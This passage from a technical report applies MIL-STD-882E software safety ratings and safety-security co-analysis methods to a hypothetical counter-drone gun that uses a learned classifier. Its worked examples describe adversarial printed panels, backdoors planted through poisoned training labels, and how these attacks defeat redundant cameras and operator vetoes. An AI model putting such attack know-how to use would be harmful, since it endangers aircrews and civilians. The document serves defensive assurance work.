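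| 4 Influential | It informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 No safety impact | It neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information |

The engineer combines the category with the severity of the mishap to find the software criticality index (Table V):

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
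| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum tasks. If the contract leaves them out or the team doesn't finish them, the program must record a risk (Table VI):

| Index | Minimum tasks | Risk if tasks are missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
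| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

When a function with index 1 has unfinished tasks, the program manager has to document a decision either to pay for the tasks or to prepare a formal risk assessment and ask the appropriate official to accept a High risk.

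The Department of the Air Force supplement of May 2026 includes a version of these tables tailored for the AEDC test complex. That version treats Serious software risk as High, so skipping the tasks for index 2 carries the same risk level as skipping those for index 1.

### The gun before and after an attack

The gun described so far probably belongs in category 2, because it prepares to fire by itself and the operator can only stop it. Category 3 requires a person or another system to complete the command. If a few seconds is too short for a useful veto, the gun is in category 1. Categories 1 and 2 both give index 1 here, because the wrong-target mishap is Catastrophic.

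Suppose the program redesigns the gun so that it fires only after an operator presses a switch and a second camera, with its own classifier, agrees with the first. The program can then claim category 3, which gives index 2. Nagy and Sivapragasam call category 3 the safest possible category for software that controls dangerous hardware and could cause a Catastrophic mishap. They recommend it as the goal for both learned and conventional functions.

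Now an opponent sticks printed panels to a friendly helicopter. The first classifier mistakes it for a hostile drone, and so does the second, which learned from similar pictures. The operator sees a small, blurred image labelled "hostile drone" and so presses the switch. Category 3 requires independent protections for each defined hazardous condition, but the gun has none for this helicopter, because the panels defeat the classifier, its backup and the operator's display. The classifier is back in category 1, or in category 2 if the operator still has a fair chance of recognising the helicopter, and the index is 1 in both cases.

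The following figures are invented to illustrate the loss of protection. With ordinary errors, suppose the second camera misses one wrong label in 50 and the operator misses one in 20. If these failures are independent, one wrong label in 1,000 leads to a shot. With the panels, suppose the second camera repeats the first one's mistake 60% of the time, and the operator, seeing two cameras agree, approves half of the resulting shots. Then 30% of wrong labels lead to a shot, 300 times the rate for ordinary errors.

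To decide whether software belongs in category 1, the program can ask whether a single act would defeat all the protections. Asking only whether each protection can be defeated could put all software in category 1, since every protection may fail against some opponent. Engineers already apply a similar test to a shared power supply. They don't assume that every part fails at once, but they don't count two pumps on the same fuse as redundant. An opponent who has to deceive a camera, jam a radar and mislead an operator separately still faces redundant protections.

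The same test suggests how to restore category 3. A radar check of size doesn't depend on how the target is painted, and a large, unlabelled picture would let the operator see a helicopter with odd panels on it. Testers should try the panels against each protection before the program claims that protection is independent.

A fault tree, a diagram that works back from a mishap to the combinations of failures behind it, can show this kind of dependence. Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for programs and contractors, advises analysts to set the failure probability of software to 1 in a numerical fault tree to see how far the design depends on it. For the redesigned gun, a wrong shot would still require both the second camera and the operator to fail. This tree represents an attack on the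 first classifier alone, but it is too optimistic for the panels. For those, the analyst has to enter the marking as one event that feeds all three branches.

### Counting the protections that remain

Appendix B of the standard offers a second way to rate the loss, as guidance. Once the team has finished its tasks, it can rate a software defect by the number of independent, working protections that still stand between the defect and a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The criteria are in Table B-I:

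| Protections remaining | Risk | The redesigned gun |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Low | Not reached |
| Two | Medium | An ordinary wrong label, with the second camera and the operator still to fail |
| One | Serious | Panels that deceive both cameras but not the operator |
| None | High | Panels that deceive both cameras and the operator |

This method suits attacks because it doesn't require guessing how often they happen. It can also be more lenient than the ordinary risk matrix. If three protections remain, it rates even a Catastrophic mishap as Low risk, which the matrix never does.

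The wording causes two difficulties for the gun. The original design had only the operator's veto, so it fits two rows. The risk is High if no independent *interlock* remains, and Serious if one interlock *or human action* remains. The veto is a human action but not an interlock, so a cautious engineer would choose High.

The criteria also apply to a "defect" that appears in normal or "credible off-nominal" operation. After a flight trial in which printed panels had deceived the gun, a supplier would find it hard to maintain that the classifier met its specification and that such panels are not a credible off-nominal condition.

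### Why code analysis reveals little about trained weights

Moving from index 2 to index 1 adds only code analysis, which for the classifier is the task least likely to reveal the weakness that caused the move.

The joint services' guide turns the standard's short list into detailed tasks. From the requirements phase to the end of testing, it reserves five of them for index 1, and all five examine code:

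- trace every path through the safety functions and look for unused code
- check that each variable and statement in safety-critical modules has a predefined behaviour
- walk through the safety-critical code in detail
- inspect the code for contributions to faults
- write tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself (*modified condition/decision coverage*)

These tasks suit a program with a line such as "if the target is longer than three metres, do not fire", but the classifier has no such line. Its code multiplies and adds in much the same way for every picture, and the trained weights determine how it distinguishes a helicopter from a drone. A handful of pictures could exercise nearly every line of the code, and a classifier with a backdoor can run on the same code as a clean one.

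Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded in 2021 that existing methods could not analyse a trained system, and that testing every possible input would take too long even for a small system. For example, a 10-by-10-pixel greyscale picture with 256 shades has more than 10^240 possible versions. They judged that a program probably could not complete the full index 1 tasks for a learned function that might cause a Catastrophic mishap. If so, the program manager no longer has the option of paying for those tasks and can only redesign the gun or seek acceptance of a High risk.

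A contractor could argue instead that the tasks are possible, because reviewers can read the code that loads and runs the model, find it correct, and report the code analysis as complete. The standard would then no longer require a High rating. This satisfies the wording of the task list but not the purpose of level of rigor, which the Department of Defense defines as giving enough confidence that a function will perform as required. Appendix B also advises programs to assess insufficient evidence as risk. The engineer therefore has good grounds for recording the missing evidence even when the contractor has completed every listed task.

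Code analysis is still worth doing on the software around the model, because a mistake in the code that shrinks the pictures or the code that turns 30 labels into one could cause a wrong shot however good the weights are.

### Tasks that could stand in

The table sets the standard's tasks beside additions that would reveal more about the classifier.

| Standard task | What it can show about the classifier | Useful addition |
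|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Which aircraft the gun must never engage | State which disguises and markings the gun must withstand |
| Architecture analysis | Which protections share a camera, display or set of training pictures | Follow one altered marking through every protection |
| Design analysis | The type and size of the model | Check the origin and history of the training data |
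| Code analysis | Whether the software runs the model correctly | Search for inputs that break a safety condition |
| In-depth safety testing | Performance in the conditions tested | Have testers design attacks against this classifier |

**Data provenance checks** establish who collected, labelled and changed each picture. Measures of overall data quality cannot replace these checks because they can miss deliberate tampering. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* (Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, 2024) describes six such measures from earlier research, each scored from 0 to 1, including completeness, label accuracy, the share of unique samples and the balance between classes. If a worker mislabelled 300 pictures in a hypothetical set of a million, label accuracy would fall only to 0.9997. A backdoor that left every label correct would not lower it. Green lists hazard assessment and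 failure-mode analysis of data among the new analyses that safety teams may need.

**Attack testing** has to go beyond the robustness tests in the joint services' guide. For indexes 1 and 2, the guide calls for tests with abnormal, out-of-bounds and invalid inputs, such as a zero where the software expects a positive number. A photograph of a helicopter with printed panels is a valid input with every pixel in range, so the gun could pass all these tests and still fire on the helicopter.

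**Run-time monitors** check the classifier's output while the gun is operating. A monitor that blocks shots at any target too large to be a drone could be a few lines of ordinary code. Because it protects against a Catastrophic mishap, it is a safety-critical item under the standard and needs its own analysis. Reviewers could complete the code analysis for the monitor, which they cannot usefully do for the classifier. But if the monitor measures size from the same camera image the classifier uses, both might fail together.

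A program can add any of these tasks because the standard's list is a minimum, but it needs formal approval to replace code analysis with them. Appendix B advises that a tailored table meet or exceed the original. The joint services' guide recommends changing which tasks apply at each level, but not changing their wording except in special circumstances. A function with no readable logic seems a reasonable case for changing the wording.

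The guide says little about security, and none of its tasks from the requirements phase to the end of testing deals with a deliberate attack. The nearest items are questions for code reviewers, such as whether corrupted data could lead safety-critical software to a wrong decision and whether file structures are adequately protected. The glossary defines a mishap without the word "unintentional", which makes it easier to include harm that an attacker intends.

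### The Army armaments center's measures

The Army's armaments center has sponsored research on some of these substitutes. It wrote the topic for a small-business contract, and OptTek Systems and the University of Alabama in Huntsville did the first phase. Werner and colleagues, who include staff from all three organizations, describe the results.

One proposed measure, the *safety score*, adapts ordinary accuracy by weighting each kind of outcome by its cost. For a binary classifier, the outcomes are true and false positives and true and false negatives. An expert estimates the cost of each, and its weight is that cost divided by the sum of all four.

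A simplified example with invented figures shows why the weights matter. Testers run two releases of the gun's classifier on the same 10,000 tracks. Release A makes 2 wrong-target errors and misses 18 drones, while release B makes 8 wrong-target errors and misses 7 drones. Release B is more accurate, with 15 errors to A's 20. But if wrong targets carry 80% of the weight and missed drones 20%, the weighted totals are 5.2 for A and 7.8 for B. Release A is the better choice whenever wrong targets carry more than about 65% of the weight.

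Werner and colleagues suggest basing the weights on MIL-STD-882E's risk criteria, or on the program's own definitions of mission failure, to reduce the role of expert opinion. Severity categories would not distinguish the gun's two errors, because both can kill people and so both are Catastrophic, if missed drones count as mishaps at all. The score also depends on the test pictures, and a good score on ordinary aircraft is not evidence of good performance on aircraft with panels. The program would need a separate score for pictures that include an attack.

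The researchers also measured robustness by searching for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer. A low score means that a small change, accidental or hostile, can alter it. They demonstrated the search on a model that classifies foliage cover in wilderness areas, and adapted it to measure the distance between two classes that would be especially dangerous to confuse, which for the gun would be "friendly aircraft" and "hostile drone". Like the proofs of robustness described earlier, this measure probably suits faint noise better than bold printed panels.

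*Falsification* is a search for inputs, or sequences of inputs, that make a model break a safety condition. The team tried it on an open-source neural network that steers the rear car in a simulated game of follow-the-leader, and ran three searches:

- **Needless turns:** the software looked for cases in which the rear car was correctly placed but the network told it to turn. It found several, all outside the conditions that could arise in the simulation.
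- **Collisions:** it looked for manoeuvres by the lead car that would bring the two cars as close together as possible. It found several that made the rear car hit the lead car.
- **Leaving the road:** it looked for manoeuvres that would draw the rear car away from the centre line, and found some that took it off the road.

The collision and road searches resemble an evasion attack, because the lead car causes the failure without altering the network. A similar search on the gun's classifier could vary the position, size and colours of panels in a simulator until it classified a helicopter as a drone. Testers could then print the worst designs and fly them.

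Searching for needless turns requires more care when there is an opponent. Engineers can reasonably ignore inputs that can't occur, but an opponent may create inputs that are merely unusual, such as a helicopter covered in coloured squares. A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety, since it may have missed the inputs that cause one. In simulation, the method found failures in a small driving model, but the team had not yet tried it on a weapon.

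### The Army aviation approach

Army aviation is adapting the ratings as well as the tests. In the 2024 webinar *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel described the plans of the safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The office expects to assess AI systems ranging from aids for human operators to systems whose decisions a human can override. A gun that fires unless someone vetoes the shot would be at the top of that range.

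Mutuel identifies seven safety concerns across the life of an AI system:

1. defining the safety data and finding hazards in them
2. setting training requirements that cover safety
3. limiting how far developers may prune a model, which means removing parts of it to make it smaller
4. keeping the models used for training and testing independent
5. making validation comprehensive
6. building in the conditions in which the system may operate
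7. feeding experience from the field back into risk management

Addressing several of these concerns would help against an attack, although none is specifically about one. Finding hazards in the data could expose a poisoned batch of pictures. Independent testing would make it less likely that one supplier's bad data goes unnoticed in both the training and the test set. Limits on pruning matter because a smaller model may react differently to a marking that the original withstood. Testers would therefore need to repeat their attacks on the version that goes into the gun.

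The office had begun to update its software safety policy, AMCOM Regulation 385-17. Mutuel says the criteria for control authority and the method for setting level of rigor both need to be adapted for AI, but the slides don't give the new criteria. The plan covers attacks mainly through STPA, a method that examines unsafe control actions and lets safety and cybersecurity staff work on one analysis. Mutuel calls this kind of analysis a way forward but not a complete solution.

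### Newer guidance on rigor for AI

The January 2021 draft of MIL-STD-882F would have given AI its own criticality index. According to Green, the index and its matrix were still under development, but the draft already included some AI safety tasks for contractors. Mutuel's 2024 chart of planned changes again lists AI and machine learning as subjects for revision F.

A separate index could help if it reflected how much of a function's behaviour testers can examine, which control category and severity leave out.

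More recent guidance from outside the US military could supply tasks in the meantime. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies a road-vehicle AI safety framework to a learned object detector and includes a section on verifying AI components. The example is a useful starting point because a car's object detector and the gun's classifier do similar work. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* argues for borrowing from another car safety standard because MIL-STD-882 gives little detail on which mitigations suit which level of risk.

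Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) gives informative guidance on learned components in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), which covers systems that directly influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. A later MAA notice (2025) scales the scrutiny of uncrewed military aircraft to the risk to other people's lives, the aircraft's technical characteristics and its intended use. Under that approach, the gun would need more scrutiny near a busy civil airport than on an empty range, even though its control category and criticality index would be the same.

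## Methods for analysing safety and security together

In *joint analysis*, also called safety-security co-engineering, analysts examine accidental and deliberate causes of the same losses together. STPA, which the Army's aviation safety office plans to use to analyse attacks, is one of many methods for doing this. Researchers developed most of these methods for cars, trains and factories, and most appeared after the last full revision of MIL-STD-882E in 2012. A weapon program that uses one has to decide for itself which results belong in its hazard records.

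### Three ways to combine the analyses

Analysts can combine safety and security in three ways, depending on what they want to achieve:

- **Safety analysis informed by security.** The goal is a safe weapon. The safety engineer adds attacks to the causes of each hazard and leaves out attacks that cannot hurt anyone.
- **Security analysis informed by safety.** The goal is a secure weapon. The security tester uses the hazard log to decide what to attack first.
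- **A single analysis of both.** The team wants a weapon that is both safe and secure, so the theft of the gun's trained weights gets an entry even though it injures nobody.

This division comes from *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, a systematic review by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević of Mälardalen University in Sweden. They searched four databases for work published from 2012 to 2017 and narrowed 13,711 results to 33 papers. Nineteen of the papers pursued both goals, 14 used security to inform a safety analysis, and none used safety to inform a security analysis.

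*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) shows how safety documents could guide a tester. In its example, a fault tree shows that an accident follows from event A alone, from B and C together, or from E and F together. A tester with the tree can concentrate on A without having to discover its importance. On the counter-drone gun, a wrong label alone is enough to let a drone through, while a wrong shot also requires the operator to miss the mistake. A tester might therefore start with the missed-drone hazard.

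*Integrating Safety into Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation* (Lilienthal, 2023) makes a similar case for testing US weapons. Accident investigators ask why a person made a mistake, whereas those investigating a cybersecurity breach tend to stop once they have blamed human error. During the Second World War, B-17 pilots kept landing with their wheels up because they had lowered the wing flaps instead. More training did not solve the problem, but giving the two neighbouring switches different shapes did. If the gun's operator approves a wrong shot, a tester should likewise examine the display and how long the operator had to decide. Lilienthal argues from past accidents and does not report a trial of the approach on a weapon.

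The teams also have to decide whether to work together throughout or to analyse separately and then reconcile their results. In 26 of the 33 papers, safety and security were part of one activity. Lisova and colleagues consider separate analyses easier to introduce, but expect them to need more rounds of reconciliation. A unified analysis avoids some of those rounds, but it may take longer than two separate ones and find fewer hazards or vulnerabilities than specialists would. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, prefer separate teams that exchange specified information at agreed points. This would suit a weapon program, since its safety and security staff already have separate duties.

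### Shared vocabularies

Whichever arrangement a program chooses, the safety and security teams need terms that mean the same thing in both teams' records. SESAME, a European research project on groups of robots, defines a security violation as a type of failure. In SESAME's *D4.3 Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022), an attack can therefore appear anywhere in a safety model that a failure can, and the same risk estimate applies to both. The project demonstrated this in a drone case study based on power-station inspection and pest control in vineyards.

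Adach's *A Hybrid Ontology for Identifying Safety Hazards and Security Threats* offers a more detailed vocabulary. An ontology is a formal map of concepts and the relationships between them. Six of this ontology's 17 concepts come from safety, six come from security, and five are common to both. It matches an "initiating event" in safety with an "incident" in security, and an "initiator factor" with a "vulnerability".

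The last match, between initiator factor and vulnerability, is doubtful for the gun. Adach describes an initiator factor as something that triggers an event, and a vulnerability as a weakness. Printed panels trigger the wrong label, but the weakness is the classifier's sensitivity to them. A hazard record should list the panels and the sensitivity separately, because the program can fix the classifier but cannot stop an opponent from printing panels.

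### STPA, STPA-Sec and STPA-SafeSec

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that a system must avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, not only from chains of broken parts. The method suits the printed-panel attack because no part of the gun breaks.

*RL-STPA* (2026) sets out five steps, applied here to the gun:

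1. **Define the losses and hazards.** One loss is the death of a friendly aircraft's crew. The related hazard is that the gun can treat their aircraft as a hostile drone.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back. The fire-control computer commands the gun, and the operator can veto its commands. Both rely on the camera and classifier to know what is in the sky.
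3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks when giving a command, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** These explain why someone or something might give the unsafe command.
5. **Derive safety requirements.** Each requirement rules out an unsafe action.

The third and fifth steps might produce these entries:

| Command | When it is unsafe | Requirement |
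|---|---|---|
| Computer orders the gun to fire | The target is a friendly or civil aircraft | The computer must not order fire at a friendly or civil aircraft |
| Computer orders the gun to fire | No order comes while a hostile drone approaches | The computer must order fire in time to stop the drone |
| Operator vetoes the shot | The veto comes after the gun has fired | The gun must allow enough time for a veto |

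The requirements are easy to write once the unsafe actions are known. Pereira, Hirata and colleagues used this form for a bank's revolving door in *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*. They found 12 unsafe control actions, such as failing to unlock the door in an emergency, and turned them into 12 safety requirements.

*STPA-Sec*, which Young and Leveson published in 2013, brings security specialists, operators and experts on the system into the same analysis. The team asks how an attacker could cause each unsafe action. If the unsafe action is an order to fire on a helicopter, the scenarios would include panels on the fuselage, a backdoor in the classifier and a false message to the fire-control computer. The aim is to keep the important functions safe even after an attacker gets in, so the team does not have to begin by listing every weakness in every part.

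Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues (2017) developed *STPA-SafeSec* for systems in which computers control physical processes. According to Pereira and colleagues, it adds a diagram of the components and a list of attacks on the integrity and availability of each. Analysts can use the results to choose which components need detailed security tests. For the link between the gun's camera and its computer, the list would prompt them to consider altered, delayed or missing pictures. They could still miss the panels, because the link carries an accurate picture of an altered helicopter. To account for the panels, they have to include the scene in front of the camera as an input.

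All three versions of STPA can supply the hazard, its causes and some possible mitigations for a MIL-STD-882E record. The loss also helps the engineer choose a severity category. STPA is a worst-case method, so it does not provide the probability level, which stays blank. Lisova and colleagues point out that STPA-Sec covers losses of integrity and availability but not of secrecy. A program would therefore need to analyse theft of the model separately. Pereira and colleagues add that STPA-Sec does not describe how the safety and security teams share information, and that STPA-SafeSec does not distinguish between the two teams' work.

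### SAHARA

SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment) was designed for cars. Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015), in *SAHARA*, joined the hazard analysis that carmakers already performed to Microsoft's STRIDE, a list of six types of threat. The types are spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The method has four main steps:

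1. The safety team rates each hazard and gives it an *automotive safety integrity level*, which sets how strictly engineers must develop the parts involved.
2. The security team separately uses STRIDE to list threats to the system.
3. The security team rates each threat by the resources and know-how an attacker needs and by how critical the result would be. These ratings give a security level, which is higher when an attack is easier or its result is worse.
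4. The security team passes threats that could affect safety to the safety team, which adds them to the hazard analysis.

In words instead of scores, three entries for the gun might look like this:

| Threat | STRIDE type | Resources | Know-how | Criticality | Pass to safety team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels make a helicopter look hostile | Spoofing, at a stretch | A printer and access to the helicopter | High to design, low to copy | People could die | Yes |
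| A labelling worker plants a backdoor | Tampering | A job at the labelling company | Moderate | People could die | Yes |
| A thief copies the classifier's weights | Information disclosure | Access to a stored copy | Moderate | No direct injury | No |

The security team should pass on any threat that makes a dangerous attack easier, as well as those that affect safety directly. For example, stolen weights, in the last row, would help an opponent prepare the attack in the first row.

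Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos, in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, call the rating mechanism sophisticated but find no clear guidance on how to look for the risks it rates. Johnson and Kelly see an advantage in both professions using shared terms, but warn that the sessions are time-consuming and depend on every participant being competent.

SAHARA adds causes to hazards that the safety team has already identified. Its criticality rating can help the engineer choose a severity category, but its security level does not give a probability, because it combines the difficulty of an attack with the harm it would cause. Automotive integrity levels also have no direct equivalent in MIL-STD-882E. The nearest is the software criticality index, which also sets how much work a function needs, so a program could require extra testing for any function with a high security level.

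### FMVEA

FMVEA (failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis) extends failure mode and effects analysis, which many weapon engineers already know. The US Department of Defense developed the original method in the 1950s to make military equipment more reliable. Analysts divide a system into parts, list the ways each part can fail, and trace the effects. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues added *threat modes* from STRIDE, which are the ways an attacker can exploit a part.

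For each part, the analyst lists the failure modes and threat modes, works out their effects, rates the severity, and then looks for causes and estimates how likely they are. The gun's classifier might have these two entries:

| | Failure mode | Threat mode |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | It labels a helicopter "hostile drone" | It labels a helicopter with an orange tail band "hostile drone" |
| Cause or vulnerability | Too few training pictures of helicopters in haze | Nobody checks labels from an outside company |
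| Who or what triggers it | Haze | A bribed labelling worker |
| Effect | The gun may fire on the helicopter | The same |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Likelihood | Measured error rate | Attack score |

The attack score is the sum of four ratings, each from 1 to 3, so it ranges from 4 to 12. The last two columns below contain invented ratings for a foreign state that uses printed panels and for the labelling worker.

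| Property | 1 | 2 | 3 | Panels | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's motivation | Target of opportunity | Mild interest | Main target | 3 | 3 |
| Attacker's capabilities | Low | Medium | High | 3 | 1 |
| How easily the attacker can reach the system | No network | Private network | Public network | 1 | 2 |
| How common the technology is | Restricted | Commercially available | Standard | 1 | 2 |
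| Total | | | | 8 | 8 |

The panels on the helicopter get a low rating for reach because the gun has no network connection, but the attack doesn't need one. A program that used this scale for a camera would have to redefine reach to include being visible to the camera. It might also add a threat mode for deceptive inputs, because attaching the panels doesn't involve entering the gun's computer or altering its data.

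Schmittner and colleagues demonstrated the method on an engine test stand. An attacker impersonating a measuring device could intercept changes to its settings, and the resulting mismatch between devices could destroy the engine and the stand. They rated this as catastrophic, with an attack score of 8 for an insider and 7 for an outside hacker. They rated stolen login details as insignificant because the theft did no immediate harm, but noted that the details could help with later attacks. An analysis using SAHARA could leave out the stolen weights for the same reason.

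This weakness comes from the underlying method, which considers one cause at a time. The backdoor needs two events, the planting and the later appearance of the trigger. An analyst can describe both in one row, but the form does not show how they combine. Schmittner and colleagues suggest a method based on fault trees for attacks with several stages.

FMVEA directly supplies two of the four fields in a MIL-STD-882E record, causes and severity, and its system effects help identify the hazard. For the fourth field, probability, an engineer can use the measured error rate for the failure mode but should leave the field blank for the threat mode. Schmittner and colleagues warn that their attack scores are not calibrated against failure probabilities, so a score of 8 does not correspond to Remote or any other probability level in the standard.

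Researchers are still trying to connect safety and security analyses. *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework* (Armato, Khatun and Fischer, 2026) introduces numerical factors for the correlation between failures and threats in car chips. These factors could help analyse a part whose faults also make an attack easier, but a weapon program would need its own evidence for their values.

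### Attack-fault trees

An attack-fault tree shows how accidents and attacks combine to produce one undesired event. The event goes at the top, and each branch ends in either a component failure or an attack step. An AND gate means that everything directly below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of those events is enough. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) defines the simplest version, which has only these two gates.

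For the gun's original design, with one camera and an operator who can veto the shot, a small tree might look like this:

- **The gun fires on a friendly or civil aircraft (AND)**
  - The classifier labels the aircraft "hostile drone" (OR)
    - It makes an ordinary error
    - Printed panels deceive it
    - A backdoor acts (AND)
      - Someone planted the backdoor during training
      - The aircraft has an orange tail band (OR)
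        - An opponent painted it
        - It belongs to the normal paint scheme
  - The operator does not veto the shot

The analyst then looks for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event. This tree has four, each combining a missed veto with a different cause: an ordinary error, the panels, a planted backdoor triggered by a band that an opponent painted, or a planted backdoor triggered by an innocent band. The last combination needs both an attack and a coincidence, so a safety engineer who listed only accidents would miss it, and a security tester who assumed that the attacker would supply the trigger might miss it too.

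If two events are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, the gates combine them as follows:

AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The assumption of independence matters much more at an AND gate. Suppose two events each have a probability of 0.1:

| How the events are related | Both happen (AND) | At least one happens (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Always together | 0.1 | 0.1 |
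| Never together | 0 | 0.2 |

If the events always happen together, the formula for independent events makes the AND result one tenth of its true value. The error is larger for rarer events. At an OR gate with two inputs, the same mistake at most doubles the result. AND gates also usually represent the protections, so an engineer short of time should check them first.

A calculation can ignore a shared cause even when the diagram shows it correctly. In the redesigned gun, a second camera must agree with the first. Using invented figures, suppose that panels appear in one encounter in 100 and always deceive both cameras. Without panels, the first camera is wrong once in 1,000 encounters and the second once in 50. Multiplying the two cameras' total chances of error gives about 1 in 3,000, but the correct answer is about 1 in 100, because the panels alone deceive both cameras. Software that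 calculates the result one gate at a time would make this mistake, while a calculation from the minimal cut sets can count the panels once.

Some attacks also depend on the order of events. For example, altering the training pictures after the final training run cannot plant a backdoor. The survey *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) lists extensions of attack trees that include a sequential AND gate for such cases.

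Assigning a number to an attack step is harder. Nigam and colleagues argue that the usual numerical safety arguments stop making sense when analysts add attacks, because attack probabilities are of a different order of magnitude. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) joins an attack tree and a safety tree with an OR gate, and warns that the analyst has to choose how to combine their numbers. One option, which Lisova and colleagues attribute to Steiner and Liggesmeyer, is to assign a probability to each minimal cut set instead of each event. Steiner later developed this approach in a doctoral thesis on how security weaknesses can affect safety.

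According to Lisova and colleagues, a 2014 pipeline case study by Kriaa and colleagues looked for decisions that stayed valid over a wide range of values for the most uncertain parameters. Analysts can do the same for the gun by recording the probability of attack at which the risk assessment code changes.

An attack-fault tree clearly shows the causes to enter in the hazard record and how they combine. It can also give a probability, but only if someone supplies defensible numbers for the attack steps. The engineer has to know the hazard before drawing the tree, and takes the severity from the top event.

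### Comparisons of the methods

Cioroaica and colleagues applied FMVEA, SAHARA, STPA-Sec and a fourth method called CHASSIS to a group of vehicles driving close together. The leading vehicle received a speed limit by radio and passed it to the others. Their judgements of the methods covered in detail here were:

| | FMVEA | SAHARA | STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Components | Functions | Losses |
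| Gives risk ratings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs expertise in the application | No | No | Yes |
| Repeatability | High | High | Low |
| Effort | Low | Medium | High |

The repeatability ratings are opinions, since Cioroaica and colleagues did not have several teams repeat the same analysis. They expected STPA-Sec results to vary most because the method leaves more to the analyst's judgement. The effort ratings have some outside support. Cioroaica and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison on an autonomous boat, in which Torkildson and colleagues found that STPA-Sec took almost twice as much effort as FMVEA. CHASSIS, which uses diagrams of how people might misuse a system, took about 50% more than FMVEA.

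High repeatability is useful only if the form includes the right questions. Two teams using STRIDE could agree perfectly and both miss the printed panels. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes heavy reliance on expert opinion as the main limitation of all structured risk analysis.

In 2016, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner applied STPA-Sec to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle and found that it was not enough by itself. According to Johnson and Kelly, the method worked best while the design was still a concept but did not meet all the requirements for assuring safety and security together. Lisova and colleagues report that the guidance for finding deliberate causes was unclear and that the study proposed adding security elements to the control diagram. This was one case study, and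 it does not show that another method would have been enough.

The Mälardalen review by Lisova and colleagues gives reasons for caution about the whole field. Of the 33 papers it covered, 15 tested their methods in case studies, 12 gave examples, five offered only a conceptual sketch, and one reported an empirical study. None applied its method to a weapon. The review also found that the methods generally neglected frequent security updates. This matters for a classifier that an army retrains several times a year, especially if each release requires a new analysis. Johnson and Kelly warn that several major security patches can appear before one analysis is finished.

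For a weapon program, it probably makes sense to use STPA-Sec early to find hazards and dangerous commands, and FMVEA later to examine the parts. An attack-fault tree can then show how the causes of the few most serious hazards combine. Temple and colleagues combined STPA-Sec and FMVEA in a similar way for railways in 2017. For the gun, the combined approach would fill in the hazard, cause and severity fields, but it would not show how likely an opponent is to attack.

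### The Cyber Risk Assessment Framework

The Cyber Risk Assessment Framework (CRAF) is a quicker method that engineers have used on defense systems. Asplund, McDermid and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, the University of York and Rolls-Royce developed it in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (2018). It lets safety and security engineers keep their existing analyses and check whether a decision by one side creates a problem for the other.

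The central tool is a table that links data security to the data properties that matter for safety. For instance, a loss of integrity can affect data's accuracy, completeness, history or sequence. If someone could alter the labels on the gun's training pictures, the safety engineer could use the table to see that the labels' accuracy was at risk. The engineer could then ask what inaccurate labels might do and identify the wrong-target hazard.

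Either the safety or the security engineers describe their decision and the data properties it affects. The other side looks for a conflict, and the two sides resolve any they find. On one ship, security engineers wanted a password for a mode that temporarily made the engines more efficient but wore them out. Safety engineers used the framework to spot that a crew under stress could lock themselves out when they needed the mode to survive. The two sides agreed to put a physical lock on the room instead, although this meant there would be no record of who had used the mode.

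Asplund and colleagues say that several groups have applied the framework to marine and defense systems, but they give only disguised examples and had not yet published an evaluation. In one typical project, 16% of requirements concerned security, and 5% of those had unexpected interactions with safety. They estimate that finding these interactions early could save 20% of costs. They also say that rework can cost up to 25 times as much as the original work. The 20% estimate matches 16% × 5% × 25, so it is closer to a maximum than to an expected saving.

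An engineer can use CRAF to find a possible cause and to get a warning about a proposed mitigation, but still has to rate severity and probability. CRAF is less useful where safety and security are connected only physically, as Asplund and colleagues acknowledge. It should work better for the poisoned training labels than for panels on a helicopter, because the panels do not change the gun's stored data.

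### Recent applications to learned components

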